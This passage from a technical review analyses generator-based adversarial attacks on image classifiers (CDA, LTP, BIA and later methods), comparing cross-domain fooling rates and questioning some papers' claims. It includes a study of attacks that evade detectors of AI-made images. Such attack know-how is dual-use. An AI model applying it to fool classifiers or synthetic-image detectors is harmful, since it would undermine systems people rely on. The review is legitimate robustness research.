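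The relativistic loss helps consistently only with ImageNet photographs, which is the opposite of the pattern expected from the argument. CDA's average lead does fit that pattern, at 3.0 points with ImageNet photographs and 4.5 to 4.8 with comics and paintings, but the larger leads depend on one or two surrogates. The lead on comics comes entirely from the ResNet-152 surrogate, where GAP did unusually badly and may have had a poor training run. Without that surrogate, CDA is behind by nearly two points. The lead on paintings comes from two surrogates, including the ResNet-152 that the CDA paper used for its own comparison.

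Most of the transfer from other image domains doesn't require the relativistic loss. GAP generators trained on comics fooled unseen ImageNet classifiers on 71.3% of images, only about two percentage points less than GAP generators trained on ImageNet. The relativistic loss also made no visible difference in at least one case where the gap between domains was widest. With X-rays as training images and VGG-16 as the surrogate, GAP changed 23.2% of ResNet-152's predictions and CDA changed 23.3%.

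A later comparison by Nakka and Alahi also found little difference between GAP and CDA. With ImageNet images and VGG-16 as the surrogate, GAP averaged 59.2% and CDA 60.9% over 16 convolutional victim models.

In its supplement, the CDA paper splits ImageNet into two halves of 500 classes, trains VGG-16 and ResNet-50 networks from scratch on each half, and measures how well attacks transfer to classes the surrogate never learned. The relativistic loss did better than cross-entropy here too, which is good evidence that its advantage doesn't depend on one list of classes. However, both halves consist of ordinary photographs, so the test can't show that the advantage is independent of image type. Comparing the two losses would be most informative in the strict setting, but there the paper compares its generators only with random noise.

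Zhang and colleagues expect the relativistic loss to have the opposite effect. They argue that a loss computed at the surrogate's last layer depends on the surrogate's own classes, so it may overfit the surrogate's domain. They instead disturb an intermediate layer, whose features are more likely to be shared between tasks.

A simpler explanation for why paintings and comics work is that they resemble ImageNet images. Nakka and Salzmann plotted the features that DenseNet-121 extracts from each collection and found paintings and comics close to ImageNet, with X-rays much further away. In one intermediate layer of the network, the channels that respond most strongly to ImageNet photographs also matched those for paintings better than those for X-rays. A painting of a dog still shows a dog, so calling paintings a different domain probably makes the transfer sound more surprising than it is.

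Much of the attack may also come from the surrogate itself. In one set of examples in the CDA paper, a generator trained on paintings against Inception-v3 altered photographs of a bee-eater, a cardoon, an impala, an anemone fish and a crane. All five were labelled "jigsaw puzzle". Five selected examples are weak evidence, but they suggest that the generator had found a texture that ImageNet classifiers associate with one class. A generator could find such a texture with many kinds of training images.

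### From 99% to 31.5%

The CDA paper's abstract reports that generators trained on paintings, cartoons or medical images fool ImageNet classifiers up to about 99% of the time at a perturbation budget of 10. The rates near 99% come from ImageNet surrogates. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, the paintings generator fooled VGG-19, which has nearly the same architecture, on 99.0% of images, but fooled ResNet-152 on only 47.9%.

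The table below gives fooling rates for each pair of different networks, next to the universal perturbation of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues.

| Surrogate → victim | Generator, paintings | Generator, comics | Generator, ImageNet | Universal perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 → VGG-19 | 99.0 | 99.6 | 99.4 | 73.1 |
| VGG-19 → VGG-16 | 98.9 | 99.3 | 99.2 | 73.5 |
| ResNet-152 → VGG-16 | 87.0 | 88.9 | 95.4 | 47.0 |
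| ResNet-152 → VGG-19 | 85.9 | 88.8 | 93.3 | 45.5 |
| VGG-16 → ResNet-152 | 47.9 | 58.2 | 52.6 | 63.4 |
| VGG-19 → ResNet-152 | 41.0 | 42.6 | 53.0 | 58.0 |

The choice of networks matters far more here than the choice of training images. Training on paintings instead of ImageNet photographs lowers attack success by at most 12 points, while attacking ResNet-152 instead of VGG-19 with a generator trained against VGG-16 lowers it by at least 41.

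The last two rows contradict the paper's statement that its attack does much better than universal methods on unseen networks. When transferred from VGG-16 to ResNet-152, the universal perturbation scores 63.4% and the paintings generator 47.9%. The universal perturbation was made using ImageNet images, but it also scored higher than the ImageNet generator. On VGG-16 itself, all three generators score over 99% and the universal perturbation 78.3%. The generators appear to have overfitted their surrogate here, much as a per-image iterative attack does.

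Inception-v3 was a better surrogate. At the larger budget of 16, the paintings generator trained against it fooled Inception-v4 on 99.7% of 1,000 images, Inception-ResNet-v2 on 99.8% and a ResNet-152 of a newer design on 98.9%. The ImageNet generator's success rates were slightly lower, between 97.5% and 99.1%, so training on unrelated images did not hurt transfer. Transfer to an ordinarily trained victim kept improving with longer training, and the paper uses ten passes through the paintings, comics and X-ray collections. Smoothing the paintings generator's output lowered its success on the three victims to between 93.6% and 98.5%, although smoothing helps against adversarially trained models.

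The results are much weaker when the surrogate is CheXNet and the attacker has no ImageNet classifier. These are fooling rates in the strict cross-domain setting:

| Attack | VGG-19, budget 10 | ResNet-50, budget 10 | DenseNet-121, budget 10 | VGG-19, budget 32 | ResNet-50, budget 32 | DenseNet-121, budget 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 23.6 | 18.1 | 17.1 | 61.1 | 47.2 | 39.9 |
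| Generator, paintings | 47.1 | 31.5 | 29.0 | 87.1 | 69.1 | 63.8 |
| Generator, comics | 48.5 | 33.7 | 31.8 | 87.9 | 71.9 | 71.9 |
| Generator, X-rays | 40.8 | 22.0 | 20.5 | 88.1 | 62.2 | 59.5 |

At a budget of 10, the generator trained on paintings changes 31.5% of ResNet-50's predictions, compared with 18.1% for Gaussian noise. The difference is real, but 31.5% is far below 99%. The generator trained on X-rays beats noise by only about four points on ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, so it is hard to agree with the paper that it is "much better" than noise.

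The paper's conclusion reports success rates of about 88% and 72% for generators trained on X-rays and comics, "without having any knowledge of data distribution or label space". These rates require a perturbation budget of 32, twice the limit that Kurakin and colleagues chose to keep changes faint. At that budget, noise alone changes 61.1% of VGG-19's predictions. The conclusion also lists VGG-16 among the models fooled, but the matching result, 88.1%, is for VGG-19.

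Surprisingly, the ImageNet DenseNet-121 was the hardest of the three victims to fool in the strict results, even though CheXNet is also a DenseNet-121. A shared architecture evidently helps little when the networks learned different tasks from different images. It is also surprising that paintings and comics worked better than X-rays, which CheXNet was built for. The smaller number of X-rays is probably not the reason, because Nakka and Salzmann found that generators trained on ImageNet photographs improved little beyond about 5,000 images. The CDA paper notes that X-rays contain little texture, which ImageNet classifiers rely on heavily.

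The X-ray classifier CheXNet may therefore have contributed little. A generator trained on richly textured images might produce strong textures with almost any surrogate, and these may disturb an ImageNet classifier more than noise does. Training a generator against a network with random weights would be a better control than Gaussian noise. If that generator also fooled ResNet-50 on about 30% of images, CheXNet would have added nothing.

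### Earlier and later attacks across domains

The CDA paper claims to be the first to show that perturbations can cross domains with high success rates. It lists Fast Feature Fool among the methods without a cross-domain attack, but Mopuri and Garg had already tried one in 2017, when they tested their ImageNet patterns on networks trained on Places-205, a collection of photographs of 205 types of scene. The surrogate and victim had the same architecture in every pair except one, where they differed slightly.

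Mopuri and Garg report only the size of the change in fooling rate between ImageNet and Places-205. For Fast Feature Fool, the rate changed by 4.0 points on VGG-16, 6.1 on GoogLeNet and 18.6 on the mismatched pair. Assuming these are all drops, as their discussion implies, the pattern still changed about 43% of predictions on the VGG-16 trained for scenes and about 50% on GoogLeNet. This is cross-domain transfer from ImageNet to another task.

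They took the small drop as a sign that computing the pattern without images makes it transfer better across data, since the older universal perturbation's fooling rate fell by 18.9 points on VGG-16. But that rate started at 78.3%, so the older perturbation would still have fooled the Places-205 network on about 59% of images, more than the pattern computed without images did.

CDA's claim to be first therefore holds only in a narrower form. It appears to be the first method to train a generator on unrelated pictures such as paintings, and the first to attack ImageNet classifiers using a surrogate trained on images as different as X-rays. Zhang and colleagues credit CDA with the first attempt to attack a classifier without the victim's data or any classifier trained on that data, but call its strength in that setting "moderate".

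Crossing domains doesn't require a generator either. Malik, Kunhimon and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Pixel Restoration as a Pretext Task for Transferable Perturbations*, compute a perturbation for each image separately, on a surrogate that has never learned any classes. They point out that CDA, although its training images need no labels, still depends on a surrogate that someone trained on a large labelled collection. Their own surrogate is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. Each training step has three parts:

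1. Perturb an image slightly, in a single gradient step, so that the autoencoder reconstructs it badly after a rotation or after its pieces have been shuffled like a jigsaw.
2. Rotate or shuffle both the clean and the perturbed image and pass them through the autoencoder.
3. Update the weights so that both outputs come closer to the original image and the hidden features of the two become more alike.

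Malik and colleagues attack a photograph by searching for the perturbation that most increases the autoencoder's reconstruction error. With a perturbation budget of 0.08 on a 0–1 scale (about 20 out of 255), an autoencoder trained on paintings to undo rotations reduced the average accuracy of seven convolutional ImageNet networks to 30.5%. One trained on comics reduced it to 39.2%. Without the adversarial part of the training, the figures were 36.8% and 62.5%, so that part strengthened the attack much more for comics. Vision transformers were more robust to the full method, with average accuracies of 42.0% and 53.0%.

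Random noise probably can't explain these results. In the CDA paper's experiments, three ImageNet networks kept accuracies between 35% and 54% under Gaussian noise at a budget of 32. The autoencoder trained on paintings pushed accuracy below that range at a smaller budget, although the victim networks weren't all the same. This is the strict setting, because the autoencoder's training images and surrogate both come from outside ImageNet. Its result can't be ranked directly against CDA's at a budget of 10, because the budgets differ.

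Training on photographs gave no advantage. An autoencoder trained on CoCo, a collection of everyday photographs, left the convolutional networks with an accuracy of 35.7%, five points higher than the one trained on paintings did. The difference may be due to the number of training images, which was 40,000 for CoCo and 79,000 for the paintings.

*Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks* (Awad, Elhady and colleagues, 2026), a study of detectors of AI-made pictures, separates changing the images from changing the network more cleanly. The study trained attack networks on pictures from one image-making model at a time and measured recall, the share of AI-made pictures that a detector catches. Before any attack, the four detectors had an average recall of 90.4%. The learned attack cut recall to 0.7% on the detector and type of picture used in training.

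When the detector stayed the same, switching to pictures from an image-making model that the attack network hadn't seen usually made little difference. The attack failed in some combinations, and one detector had a recall of 42.6% on pictures from BigGAN, an older image-making model. Changing the detector weakened the attack much more. Average recall was 68.0% even on the familiar type of picture, and the results were very lopsided. When both the detector and the type of picture were unfamiliar, attacks trained against a detector called RINE left another, GramNet, with a recall of 6.2%, but attacks trained against GramNet left RINE with 96.4%.

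Two per-image attacks transferred better between detectors on average than the learned attack, leaving recalls of 45.8% and 51.1%. Awad and colleagues ran both with a budget of 16. The learned attack had no fixed budget, only a penalty for differing from the original picture, so the comparison isn't at equal strength.

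## Generators trained to disturb intermediate features

LTP and BIA train the generator to disturb a hidden layer near the middle of the surrogate, on the theory that networks built for different tasks have more in common there than in their outputs. Unlike CDA, they do not use the surrogate's class scores.

### Why middle layers might be shared

A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across its input. Each filter's responses at all positions form a grid called a feature map, or channel. The layer that LTP attacks in VGG-16 has 512 filters, so it produces 512 maps of 28 by 28 values for one photograph. Nakka and Salzmann synthesised images that activate single filters as strongly as possible, and found that early filters respond to edges and colours, middle ones to textures, and late ones to objects. Class scores are even more specialised, since a bird classifier has no score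 for other objects, such as teapots.

The argument for attacking a middle layer has four premises:

1. Networks with different architectures or tasks compute similar features in their middle layers.
2. They have less in common in their last layers.
3. A perturbation that disturbs the surrogate's middle features also disturbs the victim's.
4. The victim's prediction depends on those features enough to change.

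Before these attacks, *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014) pointed out that nearly all networks trained on images learn edge detectors and colour blobs in their first layer, whatever the dataset or loss, while their last layer is specific to the task, so the features must change from general to specific somewhere in between.

Nakka and Salzmann measured how similar the middle layers are using centered kernel alignment (CKA), a score between 0 and 1 that is high when two layers represent the same pairs of images as similar. They compared DenseNet-121 with two other networks on 500 ImageNet images.

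| Layers compared | VGG-16 and DenseNet-121 | ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest layers sampled | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Layers that LTP attacks | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Last layers sampled | 0.45 | 0.74 |

The middle layers are similar, but so are other layers. The last layers of ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121 are almost as similar, and the highest score, 0.83, is for a pair of layers before the ones LTP attacks. All three networks were trained on ImageNet, so the comparison can't test similarity across tasks. CKA is also symmetric, so it can't reflect differences in transfer between the two directions. An LTP generator trained against DenseNet-121 fooled VGG-16 on 99.4% of images, but one trained against VGG-16 fooled DenseNet-121 on 84.7%.

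*The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared many convolutional networks and also found a complicated relationship between similarity and transferability. More complex networks had lower similarity scores (DenseNet, for example) but were more vulnerable to some transferred attacks.

Two networks can behave identically without having matching features. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) consider a network that outputs w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its list of hidden features and w holds the weights of its last layer. A second network uses the rotated features Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw. The rotation cancels, so both networks give the same output for every image, and any change to the pixels affects both equally. But if the best possible attack on the first network's hidden features is added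 directly to the second's, and the rotation is random, its effect on the second network averages zero. With 512 features, that effect is typically about 3.5% as large as the effect on the first network, and it is as likely to help the second network as to harm it.

Gupta and colleagues found much the same in ten ResNet-18 classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Perturbations of the pixels transferred between the classifiers, but those of a hidden layer mostly didn't.

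This is less of a problem for LTP and BIA than it might seem, because they change pixels and use the hidden layer only to compute the loss. A rotation preserves distances and angles, so in the example with two equivalent networks, a perturbed image that moves the first network's features a long way moves the second's exactly as far. The networks don't need matching filters, but they do need to share the geometry of their features, meaning which images lie close together and which far apart.

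The best evidence that a perturbation disturbs both the surrogate and the victim comes from measurements inside the victim. In *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020) trained small classifiers on several hidden layers to estimate how closely each layer's features resembled those of a given class. They then attacked images one at a time, pushing them towards a chosen class. An ordinary momentum attack on the class scores had its largest effect in the surrogate's last layers, but not necessarily in the victim's. Attacks on the best middle layer changed the features strongly throughout both networks. The effect on the victims peaked at around 80 percentage points with DenseNet-121 or ResNet-50 as the surrogate, but at around 40 with VGG-19.

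A follow-up, *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack Transferability* (Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, 2020), tested whether class scores stop being useful when the tasks differ. Its attack disturbs five layers of an ImageNet ResNet-50, with or without an additional loss on the network's class scores. Against a DenseNet-121 with the same 1,000 classes, the additional loss raised targeted success from 38.6% to 57.9%. Against a DenseNet-121 trained on 15 broader classes, it lowered targeted success from 45.5% to 36.3%. However, the class scores still helped slightly between two 15-class networks that shared ten classes but no training images. Whether class scores help therefore seems to depend more on the networks' lists of classes than on their particular training images.

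None of these experiments tests the last premise on its own, that the victim model's prediction depends on the disturbed features. High fooling rates support all the premises together, but a low rate doesn't show which one failed.

### LTP: moving the features as far as possible

LTP uses the usual training loop with a different loss. If f(x) is the stack of feature maps at the chosen layer for the clean image and f(x′) the stack for the perturbed one, the generator learns to maximise

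L = ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖²

This is the sum of the squared differences over all positions and channels. The loss does not use the layers after the chosen one, labels, or the surrogate's predictions. As in the measurements by Nakka and Alahi, the trained generator mainly disturbs a few filters. Nakka and Salzmann found that, for several pairs of networks, the most disturbed filters in the surrogate and the victim look alike. This fits the argument, but they judged the similarity by eye on selected filters.

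The table gives average fooling rates at a perturbation budget of 10 on five ImageNet classifiers, leaving out attacks on the surrogate itself.

| Surrogate | Training images | GAP (%) | CDA (%) | LTP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classifiers | ImageNet | 73.5 | 76.5 | 86.8 |
| ImageNet classifiers | Comics | 71.3 | 75.8 | 88.6 |
| ImageNet classifiers | Paintings | 66.5 | 71.3 | 85.0 |
| ImageNet classifiers | Chest X-rays | 37.8 | 37.2 | 56.7 |
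| CheXNet | Comics | 60.9 | 51.9 | 70.3 |
| CheXNet | Paintings | 68.0 | 57.5 | 70.7 |
| CheXNet | Chest X-rays | 37.1 | 34.5 | 60.4 |

LTP has the highest average in every row. In cross-model transfer with ImageNet training images, it leads CDA by about ten points, and replacing the photographs with comics or paintings barely changes the results. X-rays are much less useful as training images. With them, an ImageNet surrogate does no better than CheXNet, the X-ray classifier, so the generator's training images can matter as much as the surrogate's domain.

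The last three rows are the strict cross-domain setting, where the argument for shared features ought to matter most. LTP beats CDA by a large margin, but GAP also beats CDA, and with paintings it comes within three points of LTP. Most of that transfer therefore doesn't require a feature loss. The choice of layer is also odd, because Nakka and Salzmann attack dense block 8 of the ImageNet DenseNet-121 but dense block 12 of CheXNet, which has the same architecture. If the numbering matches that of their CKA comparison, block 12 is the deepest layer they sampled, and by the shared-features argument it should be too specific to X-rays to work well.

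The strict results also differ from those in the CDA paper. For a CDA generator trained on paintings against CheXNet, the CDA paper reports a fooling rate of 29.0% on DenseNet-121, while Nakka and Salzmann report 55.3%, both at a budget of 10. Differences in training or test images may explain the gap, but it makes LTP's 70.7% hard to compare with results outside the table.

Perturbations from these generators also fool object detectors, which locate and label objects in a picture. Detectors are scored by mean average precision, which is high when they find the right objects in the right places. Without an attack, SSD detectors built on four different networks averaged 62.7. At a perturbation budget of 16, generators trained on ImageNet photographs cut this to 14.5 with GAP, 14.4 with CDA and 9.3 with LTP. Generators trained on comics cut it to 22.2, 21.1 and 10.0 respectively, so LTP weakened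 much less than the others when the training images were unrelated.

In the later comparison by Nakka and Alahi, generators trained against VGG-16 averaged 60.9% (CDA), 71.5% (LTP) and 64.8% (BIA) on 16 convolutional networks. On seven vision transformers, the best of these generators was BIA, which averaged only 18.9%. In the CDA paper, random noise at the same budget of 10 changed 17% to 24% of predictions on older convolutional networks. The two results come from different target models, but 18.9% is little evidence that VGG-16 and transformers share the features under attack.

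Shared features can't fully explain LTP's success either. When Nakka and Salzmann used the same loss in a ten-step attack on each image, the average fooling rate was 41.8%, less than half the generator's.

### BIA: turning the features in another direction

BIA replaces the distance between the features with the cosine of the angle between them, which the generator learns to minimise:

L = f(x′) · f(x) / (‖f(x′)‖ ‖f(x)‖)

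The two losses can favour different perturbations. Suppose a layer has only two values, (3, 4) for the clean image. A perturbation that doubles them to (6, 8) has a squared distance of 25 but a cosine of 1, so it doesn't improve BIA's loss. One that changes them to (5, 0) has a smaller squared distance, 20, but a cosine of 0.6. The first perturbation scores better under LTP's loss and the second under BIA's. To improve BIA's loss, a perturbation therefore has to change the proportions between features, because strengthening them all by the same factor has no effect.

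Zhang and colleagues added two optional modules. The first, random normalisation, addresses differences in brightness and contrast between datasets. A classifier normally subtracts a mean μ from each colour value and divides by a standard deviation σ, both calculated from ImageNet. Before the clean and perturbed images enter the surrogate, the module transforms them as follows:

RN(x) = σ · (x − μ′) / σ′ + μ

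The surrogate's own normalisation then cancels the outer σ and μ, leaving (x − μ′)/σ′. In effect, the module replaces ImageNet's mean and standard deviation with random values. On a 0–1 colour scale, μ′ is around 0.50 and σ′ is around 0.75. ImageNet's σ is about 0.225, so the surrogate usually receives images at roughly 30% of their normal contrast.

With VGG-19 as the surrogate, ordinary data augmentation (random crops, flips and colour changes) weakened the attack, raising the accuracy of fine-grained classifiers from 58.71% to 62.29%. Random normalisation lowered their accuracy to 47.78%.

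The other module, domain-agnostic attention, deals with feature maps that respond to the wrong part of the picture. For a photograph of a bird, one of VGG-16's maps may outline the bird while another responds mainly elsewhere. Averaging all C maps reduces the influence of any single one:

A = |Σᵢ fᵢ(x)| / C

The result is one grid, with high values where many filters respond. BIA multiplies every feature map by this grid, position by position, before taking the cosine:

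L = cos(A ⊙ f(x′), A ⊙ f(x))

The weight multiplies the features of both images, so it is squared in their product. For the same features, doubling a position's average response quadruples its contribution. The generator therefore concentrates on the regions that the surrogate responds to most, which Zhang and colleagues expect to contain the object even in a photograph from another dataset. In their example, VGG-16's averaged map for a car closely resembles that of a network trained to distinguish car models.

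### Too early and too late

In VGG-16, BIA attacks the third pooling layer and LTP attacks the convolutional layer that follows it. To choose LTP's layers, Nakka and Salzmann trained generators at about five depths in each surrogate, using 10,000 images. Attacking the first layers works poorly because disturbing them enough requires a larger perturbation. Attacking the last layers works well on the surrogate itself but transfers less well. Each surrogate's best layer was nearly always the same for every victim, including the object detectors, so an attacker could find it by testing on any other available network.

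Inkawhich and colleagues found the same pattern with per-image attacks and offered an explanation for the drop after the best layer. The classifiers they had trained on the hidden features agreed only loosely with the surrogate's final output up to that layer, but agreement rose sharply after it. This suggests that the later layers mostly take concepts that are already formed and adapt them to the surrogate's own way of classifying. Attacks on early layers caused many errors in the victim but rarely produced the chosen class.

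The best layer to disturb may depend on how different the tasks are. For BIA with ResNet-152 as the surrogate, Zhang and colleagues found that an early layer worked best against classifiers of small images of everyday objects, and a middle layer worked best against classifiers of birds, cars and aircraft. Against other ImageNet classifiers, a layer near the end did better than either. This fits the idea that features become more specialised with depth, but it seems to contradict LTP's finding that late layers transfer poorly even within ImageNet. The disagreement may be smaller than it seems, because the ResNet-152 layer used in LTP is one stage deeper than the one used in BIA.

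Zhang and colleagues chose the settings for random normalisation, and apparently the layers too, by comparing accuracies on the same tasks they use to evaluate the attack. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's task couldn't do that. LTP's more consistent results suggest the choice of layer is not a serious problem, but the benefit of random normalisation may be somewhat overstated.

### From ImageNet to birds, cars and small pictures

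The main tests of BIA use a perturbation budget of 10 and attack classifiers trained on seven datasets other than ImageNet. Three of the datasets are fine-grained, with many similar classes: 200 species of birds, 196 models of cars and 100 types of aircraft. The other four are coarse-grained. CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10 contain everyday objects and animals, and SVHN contains digits from photographs of house numbers.

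The table gives average top-1 accuracy after the attack, so lower figures mean a stronger attack. Without an attack, the averages are 90.85% on the fine-grained tasks and 85.42% on the coarse-grained ones.

| Surrogate | Tasks | CDA | BIA | BIA with attention | BIA with random normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Fine-grained | 69.94 | 51.07 | 40.65 | 43.17 |
| VGG-19 | Fine-grained | 63.64 | 58.71 | 42.68 | 47.78 |
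| ResNet-152 | Fine-grained | 57.36 | 47.08 | 41.60 | 38.67 |
| DenseNet-169 | Fine-grained | 61.91 | 29.23 | 20.75 | 27.72 |
| VGG-16 | Coarse-grained | 65.97 | 59.94 | 59.66 | 57.30 |
| VGG-19 | Coarse-grained | 74.30 | 59.93 | 60.14 | 58.35 |
| ResNet-152 | Coarse-grained | 65.92 | 64.59 | 64.76 | 61.98 |
| DenseNet-169 | Coarse-grained | 65.14 | 66.73 | 67.32 | 62.85 |

On the fine-grained tasks, BIA is clearly better than CDA, and both modules improve it further. The coarse-grained results are much closer. BIA's lead there comes mostly from the two VGG surrogates, and with DenseNet-169 it is slightly behind CDA. Attention makes almost no difference on these tasks, but random normalisation helps with every surrogate. Part of the reason may be that the coarse-grained victim models normalise their inputs with a mean and standard deviation of 0.5 instead of ImageNet's values, a mismatch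 that Zhang and colleagues suggest the module reduces.

The fine-grained victims may also be easier to fool because they started from ImageNet weights. Bird and car datasets have only a few thousand images, so engineers usually fine-tune a network already trained on ImageNet. These victims use ImageNet's normalisation, which suggests that they were trained this way. If so, they resemble the surrogate partly because they inherited ImageNet features, and the results are weaker evidence that separately trained networks learn the same features. Bird and car classifiers trained from random weights would be a better test.

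BIA's results on ImageNet itself fit the claim that class scores are more specific to one network. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, CDA was slightly stronger on VGG-16 and on the closely related VGG-19, where it left 0.77% accuracy compared with 3.61% for BIA. BIA was stronger on less similar networks. It reduced accuracy to 26.97% on DenseNet-121, compared with 38.89% for CDA, and to 41.20% on Inception-v3, compared with 54.02%.

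Training BIA against VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169 together made it much stronger than training against VGG-16 alone. SENet-154's accuracy under attack fell from 52.99% to 29.15% on birds and from 60.31% to 36.87% on aircraft. But training against DenseNet-169 alone reduced it to 29.29% and 27.84%, so most of the improvement probably came from including a better surrogate.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced ImageNet with 5,794 bird photographs and a bird classifier. BIA still transferred better than CDA, leaving classifiers with 44.15% accuracy on ImageNet (against 50.99% for CDA) and 57.90% on aircraft (against 71.17%). But on the four coarse-grained datasets, the two methods were within about a point of each other. BIA's advantage evidently depends on the pair of tasks, so disturbing a middle layer doesn't guarantee it.

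### The street-number problem

These are the results for the individual coarse-grained datasets with VGG-16 as the surrogate:

| Accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 93.78 | 74.27 | 77.59 | 96.03 |
| CDA | 66.41 | 32.37 | 72.91 | 92.17 |
| BIA | 57.38 | 22.47 | 69.45 | 90.44 |
| BIA with attention | 55.16 | 21.71 | 70.00 | 91.76 |
| BIA with random normalisation | 52.81 | 20.82 | 67.55 | 88.03 |

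The SVHN classifier still classifies 88% of digits correctly under the best of these attacks. Using DenseNet-169 as the surrogate lowers this only to 81.54%. Attention weakens the attack on SVHN with all four surrogates, and five repeated runs with VGG-16 confirm that this isn't chance. Apparently, the regions that many ImageNet filters respond to are not the ones that matter for recognizing a digit.

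Low resolution can't be the main reason for the failure, since BIA and its variants lower accuracy by 36 to 41 points on CIFAR-10, whose images are also 32 by 32 pixels. Contrast can't be the main reason either, because the standard deviation of SVHN's colour values is about half of ImageNet's. A budget of 10 is therefore larger relative to the variation in the images and should, if anything, make the attack easier.

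A natural explanation is that digits have little in common with ImageNet's animals and objects. But similar images are evidently not enough for transfer, since BIA lowers accuracy by only eight points on STL-10, whose pictures come from ImageNet. How the victim was built and trained must matter too.

The SVHN result has at least two possible explanations. The SVHN classifier may compute different intermediate features from an ImageNet network. Or it may compute similar texture features but identify digits mainly from their outlines, so that disturbing the textures changes few predictions. An experimenter could distinguish between these explanations by measuring how far BIA's perturbations move the classifier's intermediate features, compared with random noise of the same size. Large movements with few errors would favour the second explanation.

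## Later changes to what the generator is trained on

Most generator methods since 2022 keep BIA's loss, or one close to it, and add another training signal. They also share a standard experiment, which makes them easier to compare than the earlier methods. The attacker trains the generator on ImageNet photographs against VGG-16 with a perturbation budget of 10, then tests cross-domain transfer by attacking nine classifiers, three each for birds, cars and aircraft. The classifiers' average accuracy, called the fine-grained average, is 90.85% without an attack, 51.07% under plain BIA and 49.91% under LTP.

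### Image frequencies

An image's low spatial frequencies carry broad areas of light and colour, and its high ones carry fine detail. In *FACL-Attack*, Yang, Jeong and Yoon (2024) assume that datasets differ mainly at these two extremes and that the middle band holds shapes the datasets share. They separate the bands with the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns with one coefficient each.

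Their method changes the training loop in two places. Before half of the images in each batch enter the generator, it adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8 and multiplies every low and high coefficient by a random factor between 0.99 and 1.01. It also adds two terms to BIA's loss. Leaving out the weights, the generator minimises

L = cos(f(x), f(x′)) + cos(f(x_mid), f(x′_mid)) − cos(f(x_rest), f(x′_rest))

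Here f gives the surrogate's hidden features, x_mid contains only the image's middle frequencies, and x_rest contains the others. The generator therefore has to disturb the features of x_mid while leaving those of x_rest nearly unchanged.

FACL-Attack lowers average classifier accuracy on the fine-grained datasets to 44.05%, compared with 51.07% for BIA. Part of the difference is chance or set-up, because Yang and colleagues retrained BIA with three random seeds and got an average of 49.73%, with a standard deviation of 1.18 points. FACL-Attack's randomisation alone lowers accuracy to 46.24% and its new loss alone to 45.36%, so combining them adds little.

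The gain is better established than the explanation for it. Randomising the middle band, which should be left alone according to the theory, still lowers the average to 48.17%. Yang and colleagues suggest that the Gaussian noise may be responsible, which is plausible because the noise reaches every band and a 1% change to a typical high-frequency coefficient is tiny compared with it. Choosing the right bands seems to lower the average by about two more points. Yang and colleagues also chose the strength of the randomisation by its cross-domain results, though with a different surrogate, so the settings may suit these tasks better than others.

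### Text guidance

CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, trained on 400 million captioned images to give an image and its caption similar feature vectors. An attacker can use it to specify in words what a perturbed image should stop resembling.

Aich and colleagues introduced GAMA in 2022 for photographs that contain several objects. It trains the generator to move the surrogate's features for the perturbed image towards CLIP's features for a caption that doesn't fit the picture, and away from CLIP's features for the clean image. This requires the surrogate's layer to have 512 channels, because CLIP's vectors have 512 entries. GAMA reaches 48.56% in the standard experiment.

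The team behind FACL-Attack argues that mixing features from two such different networks makes training harder. In PDCL-Attack, Yang, Jeong and Yoon (2024), in *Prompt-Driven Contrastive Learning for Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, keep BIA's loss for the surrogate and add a separate loss computed entirely within CLIP:

L_text = ‖φ′ − τ′‖² + max(0, 1 − ‖φ′ − τ‖)²

φ′ is CLIP's vector for the perturbed image, τ its vector for the name of the true class, and τ′ its vector for a wrong class. To choose the wrong class, the method draws 16 classes at random and takes the one least similar to the clean image. The first term pulls the perturbed image towards the wrong class, and the second pushes it away from the true one.

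When the caption is "a photo of a" followed by the class name, the average is 46.69%. Replacing "a photo of a" with 16 learned vectors lowers the average to 43.91%. These vectors have no readable meaning, and the team trains them beforehand to make CLIP a better classifier. Rewording the caption by hand makes little difference, with results between 46.14% and 47.81%.

The second term may contribute very little. All the vectors have length 1, so the term is zero unless the cosine between the perturbed image and the true class name exceeds 0.5. In CLIP, the cosine between a clean photograph and its caption is usually lower than that. If the same holds here, the method gains little from the true labels, although it requires them. A control that disturbs CLIP's image features without any text would separate the effect of the captions from that of adding a second, very well trained surrogate.

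PDCL-Attack with a budget of 9 reduces the classifiers' average accuracy to 50.23%, nearly the same as BIA with a budget of 10. Its advantage is therefore equivalent to raising the budget by about one brightness level out of 255. PDCL-Attack takes about 33 hours to train, compared with 12 for BIA.

GACRS, presented in *Generative attack in complex real-world scenarios* (2026), returns to images containing several objects. Earlier CLIP-guided attacks sample their captions at random, which according to the paper biases the selection and limits each scene to two categories. GACRS clusters the text and uses the clusters to guide sampling, aiming for more varied and relevant captions. It also borrows from curriculum learning by training on easy images before harder ones, which is meant to help the generator learn perturbations that generalise better. The paper reports that GACRS beats comparable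 methods within the training domain, in other domains and on other tasks.

### Surrogates trained without labels

dSVA, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2025, replaces the surrogate itself. It trains the generator to disturb the features of two vision transformers that learned from images without labels. One of them, DINO, learned to give matching outputs for different crops of the same picture, which favours overall structure. The other, MAE, learned to fill in hidden patches, which favours local texture. The hope is that features learned without a list of classes are less tied to any one task, as with the autoencoders of Malik and colleagues. Comparing dSVA with a method trained against VGG-16 can't test this on its own, because the two surrogates also differ in architecture.

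### One generator per neuron

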